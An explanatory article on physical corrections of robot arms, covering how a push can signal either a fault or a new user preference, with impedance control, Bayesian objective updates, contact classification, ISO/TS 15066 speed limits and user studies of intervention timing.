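# Physical corrections of robots: telling a fault from a new preference

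## What a physical correction is and the two things it can mean

A physical correction is a deliberate push, pull, twist or guiding motion that a person applies to a robot during its task to change what the robot does. Researchers call such contact physical human-robot interaction. For a long time they mainly studied how a robot could respond safely to a push, but more recently they have looked at what it could learn from one.

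The same push can mean either that the robot is failing at something it should already be doing or that the person wants something nobody has told it. A robot that confuses the two can record a safety fix as one user's preference, or apply a personal preference to every robot that runs the same software.

Corrections are only one way to teach a robot. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes corrections, which adjust segments of a motion, from demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through examples of the task, and from rankings of trajectories the person has watched. "Intervention" is a broader term than "correction" and includes any time a person takes over or changes a robot's motion during a task, by hand or by remote control.

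### An arm, a mug and a laptop

A robot arm takes a mug of coffee from a cabinet and carries it down to a table, where someone sits beside an open laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example, which is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The sequence of positions and orientations that the arm passes through on its way down is its trajectory. Many trajectories would deliver the mug, so the robot needs a rule for scoring them, and that rule is its objective, or reward function. Most of the work on corrections builds the objective out of features, which are measurable aspects of a trajectory such as the tilt of the mug, its height above the table or its closeness to the laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much it counts. In symbols:

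$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)=\sum_{t}\theta\cdot\phi(x^t)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $x^t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, $\phi(x^t)$ is the list of feature values in that state, $\Phi(\xi)$ is their total over the trajectory, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The robot plans the trajectory with the highest $R$.

As an invented example, suppose tilt has a weight of −2, height −1 and closeness to the laptop 0. A path straight over the laptop has totals of 0.1 for tilt, 0.3 for height and 0.8 for closeness, so it scores −0.5. A path around the laptop has totals of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so it scores −0.6. The robot therefore carries the coffee over the laptop, which is the correct choice under its objective. If the laptop's weight changes to −1, the scores become −1.3 and −0.7, and the robot goes around.

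A policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In a robot that plans, the policy amounts to the planned trajectory plus the controller that tracks it. In many other robots, the policy is a neural network trained on examples, which may contain no explicit objective.

### Why a robot that yields will repeat itself

The most common way of making a robot arm safe to push goes back to 1985, when Hogan studied how arms should behave in contact with objects in *Impedance Control*. His examples included drilling, grinding and prosthetic limbs. He argued that commanding only position or only force is not enough for these tasks, because the arm and its surroundings exchange mechanical work. Objects respond to force by moving, so the arm should respond to being moved by exerting force. The controller therefore commands a path and sets how strongly the arm resists being off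 it. Hogan called this resistance a "disturbance response".

Losey and colleagues write the resulting motion as that of a mass on a spring with a damper:

$$M(\ddot q-\ddot q_r)+B(\dot q-\dot q_r)+K(q-q_r)=u_h$$

The arm's actual configuration is $q$, the planned one is $q_r$, and the dots mark velocity and acceleration. $M$, $B$ and $K$ are the inertia, damping and stiffness that the person feels, and $u_h$ is the person's push. A lower $K$ makes the arm feel softer. Along a single direction, a steady push of 20 newtons against a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path.

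When the person lets go, the right-hand side drops to zero, which leaves the equation of a damped spring, and the deviation $q-q_r$ dies away. The equation doesn't change the plan $q_r$, which came from the planner, so if the plan had the mug tilted, the mug tilts again. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) gives the example of a friend who is about to spill a drink. If you grab the friend's hand, the friend understands the correction, but a robot under this kind of control goes back to spilling as soon as you let go.

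Other classic responses share the problem. A robot can resist the force, or it can switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors carry only the arm's own weight and the person can move it freely. Bajcsy teaches in *Sources of human feedback* that in all of these strategies the robot resumes its original behaviour afterwards.

Impedance control works as Hogan designed it to when it returns the arm to its path, and that response is correct when the arm has caught on a rough surface. The learning robot that Losey and colleagues built still uses a simplified impedance controller, but they changed how the robot determines $q_r$ after a push.

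### From disturbance to information

The change came in stages. Some researchers let the robot adjust how firmly it held to its path. Losey and colleagues describe a 2016 controller, based on game theory, that became less stiff as the person pushed harder. That robot learned when to give way but kept the same planned path. Others bent the trajectory towards the push without changing the robot's objective. According to Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, most work on corrections took this approach. A third line of work learned an objective from corrected trajectories but applied it only the next time the robot ran the task.

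In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and two co-authors went further by updating the objective during the task. It helps to learn an objective and not just a new path, because a person who pushes the arm closer to one table will probably want it close to the next table too. A robot that has changed a weight in its objective can act on that without a second push.

Their reasoning is short. The robot's trajectory was the best one by the robot's objective, and the person went to the trouble of changing it, so the objective must be wrong. They treat the weights $\theta$ as something the person knows and the robot does not, and each push as evidence about them. If $b(\theta)$ is the robot's current probability distribution over the possible weights, Bayes' rule gives

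$$b^{t+1}(\theta)\propto P(u_h^t\mid x^t,u_r^t;\theta)\,b^t(\theta)$$

where $u_r$ is the robot's own action. The whole disagreement between the old view and the new one sits in the factor $P$. Suppose pushes are random disturbances. Then $P$ is uniform and takes the same value for every $\theta$; multiplying every probability by the same number and rescaling leaves them all where they were, and the robot learns nothing. Suppose instead that people push in ways that make things better by their own lights. Losey and colleagues model this as

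$$P(u_h\mid x,u_r;\theta)=\frac{e^{Q(x,u_r+u_h;\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,u_r+\tilde u_h;\theta)}\,d\tilde u_h}$$

in which $Q$ is the total reward to expect from the combined action if the robot behaves optimally from then on. A shove away from the laptop is likely from someone whose laptop weight is strongly negative and unlikely from someone who does not care, so the shove shifts probability towards the first sort of person. Solving this exactly takes far too long for a moving arm, and the researchers replace it with a simple rule that adjusts the weights at each push.

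They tested the idea with 10 participants and three household tasks. In one the arm tilted a cup, in another it moved too far above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each participant worked with the learning robot and with one that used impedance control alone. With the learning robot, people spent less effort and less time pushing, and the trajectories were closer to the objective the experimenters had set. This is decent evidence that learning works better than springing back when a correction is needed, but not that a robot can tell when one is needed. The robot started every task with a wrong objective by design, so the assumption that a push means a wrong objective was already true.

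### The two roles of a correction

The three tasks differ in how clearly the robot is making a mistake, though this difference didn't matter for the experiment. Anyone would call a tilted cup of coffee a mistake, but carrying the cup higher than someone likes hardly counts as one.

Several authors make this distinction in passing. Shek, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, write that feedback during an intervention "can either correct undesirable behavior or indicate additional preferences". Losey and colleagues contrast a robot that holds the cup at an angle that will spill the coffee with one that carries it higher above the table than the person likes. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, list three reasons people correct a robot: task progress, safety constraints and user preferences. Corrections made for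 the first two reasons will usually be responses to a mistake.

The most useful way to distinguish a fault from a new preference is by the standard that already applied to the robot. A fault is behaviour that fails that standard. A new preference is something a person or place wants that nobody had told the robot, even though its behaviour met the standard. The standard can come from a specification, a safety rule or an earlier instruction. Some of it is unstated, such as a customer's expectation that the robot won't spill the coffee.

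Under this definition, the robot's objective is different from the standard. If the designer forgot to include tilt in the objective, the robot can spill coffee and still get a full score, so it cannot find its faults just by checking that score. A preference also becomes part of the standard once someone has taught it to the robot. If a person showed the arm yesterday how to keep the mug low and it carries it high again today, today's push corrects a fault.

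A new preference can also come from a change in the task rather than from taste. Shek and colleagues describe a factory robot that carries printed parts from a 3D printer to a cleaning bin. The process changes, and each part now has to stand upright in a scanner on the way. An operator drags the arm to the scanner, holds the part there for a few seconds and then guides the arm to the bin. The robot's old route was correct until the process changed. Their method, Object Preference Adaptation, handles faults and new preferences in the same way, by adjusting how the robot relates to particular objects.

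Back at the table, four pushes show how the definition works.

In the first case, the mug is tipping and coffee is at the rim. The person twists the gripper level. Keeping the coffee in the mug was part of the job from the start, so the tipping is a fault, whatever caused it. One possible cause, according to Robohub, is that the robot did not detect the liquid in the cup.

In the second, the mug is level and on course to land safely, but it is travelling 40 centimetres above the table and the person wants it lower, so they press the arm down. The standard didn't include height, so this is a new preference. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a correction shows that the person prefers the new motion to the one it replaced, not that the new motion is ideal. The person might press the mug down to 25 centimetres but prefer 15.

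In the third, the mug is tipping while the arm heads over the laptop. The person grabs the gripper, levels it and pulls the arm around the laptop in one movement. The levelling corrects a fault. The detour, if nobody had ever said anything about electronics, is a new preference. (One could argue that any robot sold for carrying drinks should know better, and then the detour corrects a fault as well. The category depends on the standard, and people can disagree about the standard.)

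A pull on a robot's arm does not by itself show what the person wants changed. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and that any of these could be the reason for the correction. They put a harmless cup next to the laptop and gave several learning models example motions that led the arm away. No model identified the laptop as the thing to avoid. One came close when the researchers kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. The researchers generated the examples themselves, so the result is about the information in the motions and is little evidence of how ordinary users would behave.

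In the fourth case, the person reaches for the laptop and accidentally knocks the robot's arm with an elbow. The joints register a force much like those in the other cases, but the push indicates neither a fault nor a preference, and it isn't strictly a correction because it was unintentional. The older view of pushes as disturbances is correct here, so the arm should yield, return to its path and learn nothing.

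Even a deliberate push does not prove there was a fault. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that sorted coloured shapes. They sometimes corrected placements that would have succeeded and left some failures uncorrected.

### What depends on the answer

While the robot is still carrying the mug, it may not matter much whether it interprets the correction as a sign of a fault or as a new preference. The person wants the mug held level or carried lower, and the robot can do that in either case. The interpretation matters a good deal afterwards, as a comparison of reasonable responses shows.

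| | Fault | New preference | Accidental bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to update | Whatever failed: a weight, a sensor, the policy | The objective, with what this person or place wants | Nothing |
| For whom | Everyone the robot serves, and other robots with the same defect | The person or place that asked | Nobody |
| For how long | For good, once the repair has passed its tests | Until the person or the place changes | No time at all |
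| Whether to tell the developer | Yes | Seldom, unless many users ask for the same thing | Only if bumps keep happening |

Suppose the robot treats the push on the tipping mug as a preference. From then on it keeps mugs level for that person, but it has no such preference stored for a guest, so it spills coffee in the guest's lap. The developer also never learns that the whole product line tips mugs.

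The opposite error, treating a new preference as a fault, is less dramatic and may be harder to spot. Suppose the factory robot's detour to the scanner is recorded as the repair of a fault, and the developer ships it to every site. Robots in factories without a scanner would then make a pointless stop or look for a machine that isn't there. The developer would also be treating the detour as permanent, like the rule against spilling coffee, when the preference behind it may change. Losey and colleagues note that people's objectives differ between users and can change from one task to the next and even from day to day.

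### The case for a single hidden objective

There is a serious argument that the robot need not bother with any of this. Jeon and colleagues give its most general version. All sorts of human behaviour, they propose, can count as a choice that the person makes, often without thinking of it as one, among options that would lead the robot to do different things. If the person picks option $c^*$ from a set $\mathcal C$, then

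$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

where $r$ is the reward function the person has in mind, $\psi$ translates an option into a robot trajectory, and $\beta$ says how reliably the person picks the better option. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. For a push, they are all the displacements the person could have applied at that moment, and $\psi$ spreads the chosen one smoothly along the rest of the path. For the off switch there are just two options, pressing it or leaving it alone. Pressing it means "what the robot did so far, followed by standing still", so the robot can infer that standing still scored higher than whatever it was about to do.

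The robot then uses all feedback to estimate a single reward function. On this view, levelling the mug and pressing it lower are the same kind of correction, since both show how the person would like the coffee carried. The robot can pool evidence from pushes, demonstrations and emergency stops. It needs no separate classifier for faults, which would make errors, and nobody has to write down a standard in advance. The 10-person study also supports this view, because one update rule handled both the tilted cup and the high cup. A robot whose only job is to finish the current task well has little reason to distinguish faults from new preferences.

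But several of the decisions in the table remain open. The model of Losey and colleagues holds $\theta$ constant during the task and describes what the person pushing the robot wants. Some other part of the system has to determine how much of what the robot learned should carry over to the next person or to next month.

Under the single-objective view, the robot also treats every correction as evidence that its objective is wrong. Losey and colleagues assume that the robot knows its own state, which is reasonable in a laboratory. But suppose a wrist sensor is off by five degrees, so that a tilted mug registers as level. When the person levels the mug, the sensor reports a tilt. A robot that learns only about weights will infer that the person prefers tilted mugs and lower the penalty on tilt, even though the original weight was correct and the sensor is still faulty.

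A weighted sum can also make the robot accept a fault in order to satisfy a preference. With the earlier invented weights of −2 for tilt and −1 for height, suppose a lower path requires the wrist to tip a little, which adds 0.2 to the tilt total and takes 0.3 off the height total. At first the robot rejects the path, because it would lose 0.4 to gain 0.3. The person then presses the mug down a few times for comfort, and the height weight moves to −1.5. The gain is now 0.45, so the robot takes the path and the mug tips and spills, even though the person only wanted it lower.

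The single objective could be modified to address this. Tilt could have a hard limit instead of a weight, and the hidden objective could have one part that all users share and another for each person. Both changes are mathematically possible, and either would probably help. But someone, or something, would still have to decide which features get a hard limit and which part of the objective a given push should change, which amounts to deciding whether the push corrects a fault or expresses a new preference.

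## Judging whether a push was deliberate and what prompted it

The robot had nothing to learn from the elbow that knocked its coffee-carrying arm. A bystander would see that at once, but the robot has to work out from a record of forces, and perhaps a camera image, whether the person meant anything by the contact.

### How the robot detects a push

Many robot arms have torque sensors in their joints. Holding the arm up and moving it along its path takes a certain torque at each joint, and a model of the arm predicts how much. Any torque beyond the prediction should come from outside. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, write this as

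$$\hat\tau_{ext}=\tau_{meas}-\big(M(q)\ddot q+h(q,\dot q)\big)$$

where $\tau_{meas}$ is the measured torque, $M(q)$ is the arm's inertia in its current configuration, and $h$ covers gravity, friction and the effects of the arm's own speed. Suppose the model predicts 12 newton-metres at one joint and the sensor reads 18. The leftover 6 is what a 15-newton push would produce if it acted at right angles, 40 centimetres from the joint.

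This works only if the prediction is good. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from touch and force, lists the need for an accurate model of the arm as a limitation of joint-torque sensing. If the robot models the mug in its gripper as empty when it holds 300 grams of coffee, the coffee's weight adds about 1.8 newton-metres of unexpected torque at a joint 60 centimetres away. In the torque data, this looks like someone leaning lightly on the gripper the whole time. Sensors also drift with wear and age, according to *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025).

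A force sensor at the wrist avoids some of these problems but misses a knock on the forearm. Joint sensors pick up contact anywhere along the arm. Touch-sensitive skin can show directly where the contact is if it covers that spot.

To avoid reacting to noise, Song and colleagues combine the leftover torques into one number, smooth it, and declare a contact only when it stays above a threshold for several samples in a row. They then identify which segment of the arm the person touched by finding the outermost joint with leftover torque, since a push loads the joints between the touched segment and the base but not the joints further out. The method assumes a single point of contact, which isn't the case when someone grabs the arm with both hands.

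### Telling a knock from a correction

A collision tends to produce a sudden spike in force, while a guiding hand builds up force more slowly. According to *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly*, earlier methods used this difference by monitoring how fast the joint torque changes or which frequencies the signal contains. *An online human–robot collaborative grinding state recognition approach* describes a classifier by Golz and co-authors, who trained a support-vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, on features from a physical model of contact and from real impacts. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses recurrent neural networks, which process the signal as a sequence, in two stages. The first detects contact with a person, and the second classifies it as intentional or not. The robot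 then either follows the push or moves out of the way.

These cues may fail when someone corrects the robot in a hurry. A person who sees coffee about to spill will grab the arm fast and hard, and the signal may look just like a collision. A classifier that relies on these cues could therefore discard the corrections that matter most for safety.

Newer work has moved on to interpreting what a deliberate push means. Song and colleagues recorded 500 brief contacts with a seven-joint arm, each lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds. They trained a network to sort the contacts into five instructions: guide the arm along a new path, keep a wider distance, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. The average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.904. On 250 further contacts in rearranged workspaces, it was 0.871. The network often confused guiding with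 keeping a distance, because people do both by pushing sideways.

The network did much worse, at 0.583, when it had only the force and the arm's speed. The rest of its accuracy came from context, such as the contact's distance from the edge of the workspace and whether the push pointed at a possible target. A robot that keeps only the force record therefore lacks much of the information it needs to interpret a push.

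None of the five classes covers accidental contact, so the system treats every contact that passes the detector as an instruction. An elbow knock could make the robot slow down or switch targets. The score of 0.904 therefore measures how well the system classifies deliberate pushes, not whether it can tell them from accidental ones.

Real accidents are also hard to collect. *LiHRA* (2025), a dataset for monitoring risk around robots, contains intentional contacts during handovers and unintentional collisions, but the collisions were staged by an actor told to behave as if the robot had hit them by accident. A classifier trained on such data learns to recognize staged accidents, and it is an open question whether people who don't see the arm coming move the same way.

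### What the robot does before it knows

The robot has to be safe before it finishes this analysis. In factories, the main reference is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. For work that allows contact, it limits the force and pressure on each part of the person's body, and engineers convert those limits into a maximum robot speed before contact. The speed limit applies whether or not the person means to touch the robot.

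Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through the conversion. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them for the soft tissue. The energy that goes into the spring must not push the force above the limit $F_{max}$, which gives

$$v_{max}=\frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{m_R+m_H}{m_R\,m_H}}$$

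The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms. With invented values of 4 kilograms for the robot's effective mass, 40,000 newtons per metre for tissue stiffness and 300 newtons for the force limit, the robot may approach at up to about 1.3 metres per second. If the forearm is pinned against a table and can't recoil, $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the maximum speed falls to 0.75 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification doesn't model the pinned case separately. It distinguishes only brief contacts, under half a second, from sustained ones, and allows at least twice the force for the brief ones.

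The limits for sustained contact are based partly on a study that measured when pressure starts to hurt at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. A frail person in a care home may feel pain at a lower pressure. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that any safety claim should specify the intended users, the task and the kinds of contact it allows. It also warns that an arm that looks compliant can still cause harm, for instance through its speed or a narrow edge.

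The 2025 revision of the main industrial standard, ISO 10218, adopted these contact limits unchanged. It also stopped treating a robot as collaborative in itself, so engineers now have to assess the whole application. But Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the part for robot manufacturers excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public. That part therefore covers the factory robot that carries printed parts but not an arm that serves coffee in someone's kitchen.

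The length of a contact alone can't show that it was a correction. All the deliberate contacts that Song and colleagues recorded lasted more than half a second, but a hand trapped between the arm and the table also produces a long contact. An arm under impedance control will keep pushing towards its planned path and press into the trapped hand. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) trained networks to tell trapping from collision on a robot whose platform rests on several legs. The networks correctly classified 80% of the trapping cases and 85% of the collisions.

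With error rates like that, the robot's first response should do little harm whatever the reason for the push. The robot can stop pushing against the contact, give way where it has room, and save the recording for later. It doesn't need to change its objective in that first half-second.

### What makes people step in

The usual assumption is that people deliberately correct a robot only when it is about to fail. Wang and colleagues tested this in the 2025 shape-sorting study mentioned earlier, in which 60 participants each supervised 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in its matching hole. The robot's own plan would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% of the time for the other half.

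The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some participants saw short, direct motions, some saw "legible" motions, which exaggerate their direction to reveal the goal early, and others saw motions that first headed for the wrong place. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

People left 11.3% of the worse robot's failures uncorrected, against 2.8% for the better robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot and so miss its failures. People also corrected 9.8% of the placements that the better robot would have got right, against 2.0% for the worse one. With legible motion, they stepped in about 1.2 seconds earlier when the robot was the better one. Legibility made no significant difference to how well people predicted failures.

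Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more forgiving of a clumsy one. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the clumsy robot needed three times as many corrections. However, people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against fatigue.

The direction of the result should be treated with caution because the published rates are inconsistent. The worse robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 placements. If people missed 11.3% of those failures and left nearly all the successes alone, about a quarter of the placements they left alone should have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the better robot. The paper reports 4.1% for the worse robot and 7.1% for the better one. Swapping the labels of the two groups would make the figures agree much better but would also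 reverse the finding. Under either labelling, the rates of missed and unnecessary corrections depended on how good the robot was.

A deliberate push is thus good evidence that someone was dissatisfied but weaker evidence of a fault. Some of the "unnecessary" corrections may even have expressed a preference about the route, because the study considered only where the shape ended up. A lack of intervention is also ambiguous, which is a problem for methods that learn from it, such as one by Spencer and co-authors.

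People also react late. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons asked eight people to correct staged errors while an arm inserted a peg, poured from a cup or drew on a whiteboard, and found a significant delay between the start of an error and the push. A robot that examines only its state at the moment of contact may therefore miss what prompted the push, since a mug could have started tipping well before anyone touched the robot.

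In their 2026 paper on timing, Wang and colleagues studied which aspects of a robot's motion prompt a correction. Their model used seven, including how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how steady its velocity was. It predicted corrections better than a model that used only the path's efficiency. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions in most of their tests. The researchers infer that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

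### Learning from the moments before and after

Wang and Fitzgerald turned the timing of a push into something a robot can learn from. They used 876 corrections from the same shape-sorting set-up, all from the first 90% of the robot's motion. (The 2025 paper reports 60 participants, while the two later papers describe the data as coming from 120.) The method learns a value function $V$, which gives each state of the robot a score that should match how the person rates it. It learns from pairs in which one state is better than another:

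$$P(a\succ b)=\Theta\left(\frac{V(a)-V(b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the assumed noise. The larger the gap in value, the more likely the person is to prefer $a$ to $b$.

Some pairs come from after the intervention and capture how the person corrected the robot. The corrected motion should score higher than the motion it replaced, either on average over the whole path or at each of 30 matching points along it. Other pairs come from before the intervention and capture when the person stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald tried two hypotheses for these pairs. The first, monotonic decrease, is that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until they intervene, so each state should score higher than the next. The second, peak-and-drop, is that the robot first seems to make progress and then gets worse. Nobody can observe when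 the peak occurs, so the method alternates between estimating the peak and refitting the values.

The table shows the errors of the four versions with a neural network as the value function. The goal error is a KL divergence, which is zero when the robot's probabilities for the possible goals match the target distribution. The forecast error is the average error in predicting the time until the person intervenes.

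| Source of the pairs | Goal error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| After the push, whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After the push, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before the push, steady decrease | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before the push, peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot best predicted the goal, while the timing of their corrections best predicted the next intervention. A model that combined the point-by-point and steady-decrease versions did about as well as the better of the two on each task, and it beat a baseline adapted from MILE, an earlier method for learning from interventions. Its performance didn't drop significantly on people whose corrections it wasn't trained on. The order of the values before a push carries information, since the model's forecasts got worse when the researchers shuffled them.

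But both the training and the forecasts used the true goal of each placement, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. The researchers also tested the values only on recorded data, and no robot has yet used them to change its behaviour.

Working with pairs also fits Wang and Fitzgerald's earlier point that a corrected motion may be only an acceptable recovery, not an ideal motion. Suppose a person grabs a tipping mug, jerks it upright and pulls it towards their chest before setting it down. If the robot copies this correction as a demonstration, it will bring the next mug past the person's chest too. Learning only that the rescue was better than the spill would not teach it to do this.

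The shape-sorting data are a weak test of this idea, because people usually released the gripper close to the correct hole, so their corrections were nearly ideal anyway. The point-by-point version also assumes more than the idea justifies, because it requires every part of the correction to be better than the matching part of the robot's plan. A hurried rescue could easily fail to meet that requirement.

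### Learning from a bump, ignoring a gentle push

If the robot learns from a bump, it changes an objective that may have been right, and someone then has to push it back. One precaution is to scale the lesson by the probability $c$ that the push was deliberate. In the notation used earlier for updating beliefs about the weights,

$$b^{t+1}(\theta)\propto\big[c\,P(u_h\mid\theta)+(1-c)\,P_0(u_h)\big]\,b^t(\theta)$$

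where $P_0$ describes accidental forces and is the same for every $\theta$. Suppose the robot starts at 50% that the person wants the arm kept away from the laptop. A shove away from it has a likelihood of 0.8 if they do, 0.2 if they don't and 0.5 if it was an accident. With $c$ at 0.9 the robot's belief rises to 77%, and with $c$ at 0.1 only to 53%.

This protects the robot from a single bump but not from repeated ones. If people passing through a busy doorway keep knocking the arm from the same side, ten contacts at $c=0.1$ bring the belief to 77%, the same as one clear push would.

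Raising the contact threshold filters out more bumps but also misses more gentle corrections. Pang and colleagues update what the robot has learned only when the force exceeds a preset level. They also set the arm's stiffness to 300 newtons per metre, so a steady 6-newton push moves it just 2 centimetres. Someone with weak hands might push, see the arm barely move and give up. The robot would then record the task as uncorrected, and a method that treats a lack of correction as approval would make the unwanted motion more likely next time.

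## Changing the weight of things the robot already considers

A robot learns most easily from corrections that concern something it already measures. The arm carrying the coffee can calculate the mug's height and tilt along any path, but it may give one of these features the wrong weight. Bajcsy, Losey and their co-authors designed their 2017 method for this case, and several later methods use it as a baseline. Losey and colleagues give the fullest account of it and add a second way of updating the weights.

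### The objective as something hidden

They describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the list of weights $\theta$ that the person has in mind. The reward at each step is

$$r=\theta\cdot\phi(x,u_r,u_h)-\lambda\|u_h\|^2$$

The first part is the weighted sum of features from before. The second part penalises the person's effort, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the robot could score well by letting the person drag it through the task.

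The problem is too large to solve exactly while the arm is moving. With seven joints and three features, the state has 17 dimensions: a position and a speed for each joint, plus the three weights. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers couldn't exactly solve even a four-dimensional toy problem within a second.

They therefore simplify the problem in three ways. The robot plans as if it will learn the true weights a moment from now, so it never experiments to learn more about them or relies on the person's help. It keeps a single best guess of the weights, $\hat\theta$, instead of a probability for every possible set. It also plans one whole trajectory at a time, because working out the best action for every state it might reach would again be too slow.

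### From a push to a new plan

A push touches the path at one point, while the objective scores whole trajectories. The robot has to guess which whole trajectory the person would have liked, and it does so by bending its own plan:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the planned trajectory and $\xi_h$ the intended one. $U_h$ contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times, $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix $A$ ties each point on the path to its neighbours. For example, suppose a path has five evenly spaced points and a push lowers the middle one by 10 centimetres. The points on either side drop by 5 centimetres, and the two ends stay where they are. Without the ties, only the middle point would move, leaving a sharp notch in the path.

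To relate this trajectory to the weights, Losey and colleagues reuse their model of how people push, that of a noisily rational person, and apply it to whole trajectories:

$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r;\theta)\propto e^{R(\xi_h;\theta)-\lambda\|\xi_h-\xi_r\|^2}$$

A trajectory is more probable if it scores well and stays close to the robot's plan, since larger changes take more effort. The researchers combine this with a bell curve over the weights, centred on the robot's initial guess $\hat\theta^0$ and with variance $\alpha$. After an approximation that removes a difficult integral, the best guess is the $\theta$ that maximises

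$$\sum_{\tau}\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi^\tau-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\hat\theta^0\|^2,\qquad \Delta\Phi^\tau=\Phi(\xi_h^\tau)-\Phi(\xi_r^\tau)$$

The sum favours weights that rate the person's trajectories above the robot's, and the other term discourages large departures from the initial guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\,\Delta\Phi^t$$

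The new weights are the old weights plus $\alpha$ times the change in the features. In practice $\alpha$ acts as a learning rate, but the derivation also implies that it should be larger when the robot is less sure of its initial weights. The derivation treats each push as separate evidence, an assumption that Li and co-authors relaxed in 2021 for corrections that belong together.

The penalty for effort doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out. Force then matters only through how far it bends the path. Someone who pushes twice as hard bends the path twice as far and teaches the robot roughly twice as much, whether or not they meant to.

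The robot then plans the best trajectory under the new weights and follows it with impedance control. It repeats this cycle at every timestep, so a long push produces many updates. Losey and colleagues have the robot replan from the start of the task each time, even though it has covered part of the path. If it replanned from wherever the person had moved the arm, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel where the robot was heading or whether it needed another push.

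### Updating every weight or only one

Consider an invented example with two features, closeness to the table and tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot starts with weights of (0, 0), and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Someone presses the mug down towards the table and turns the wrist slightly while doing it. Compared with the robot's plan, the intended trajectory scores 0.6 more for closeness and 0.2 more for tilt. The update gives

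$$(0,0)+0.5\,(0.6,\,0.2)=(0.3,\,0.1)$$

The person wanted the weight of 0.3, but the weight of 0.1 now gives the robot a little reward for tilting the coffee. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to undo it with further pushes.

Their second rule changes only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, this rule gives (0.3, 0), so the robot lowers the mug and learns nothing about tilt. They call the first rule all-at-once and the second one-at-a-time.

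Under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot assumes that a person is trying to change only one feature at any moment. Ideally, it would compute how its best trajectory would shift if each weight changed alone, then find the shift most like the correction. That computation is also too slow. Losey and colleagues instead assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature, so the robot only has to pick the feature that the correction changed most. The person can still correct several things during a task, because the robot picks again at every timestep.

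The rule fails when the slip is larger than the intended change. If the changes in the example were 0.2 for closeness and 0.6 for tilt, the new weights would be (0, 0.3), so the robot would learn only the slip. The outcome also depends on how the features are scaled. Losey and colleagues normalise the features to have the same sensitivity, but if a designer made the tilt scale four times as sensitive, the original slip would count as 0.8 and exceed the intended change.

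Sometimes the person means to correct two things at once, such as by leveling a tipping mug while pulling it around a laptop. The robot learns only from the larger change at that moment, and it learns from the other only if that becomes the larger one before the person lets go.

### The same update for a fault and a preference

Neither rule depends on whether the robot was failing at its task. Suppose someone levels a tipping mug and the tilt feature drops by 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the tilt weight falls by 0.2. If someone else pushes a level mug down because they like it low, and closeness to the table rises by 0.4, the closeness weight rises by 0.2. The robot stores both weights in the same list, with no record that the first person corrected the robot because coffee was about to spill and the second because of a preference.

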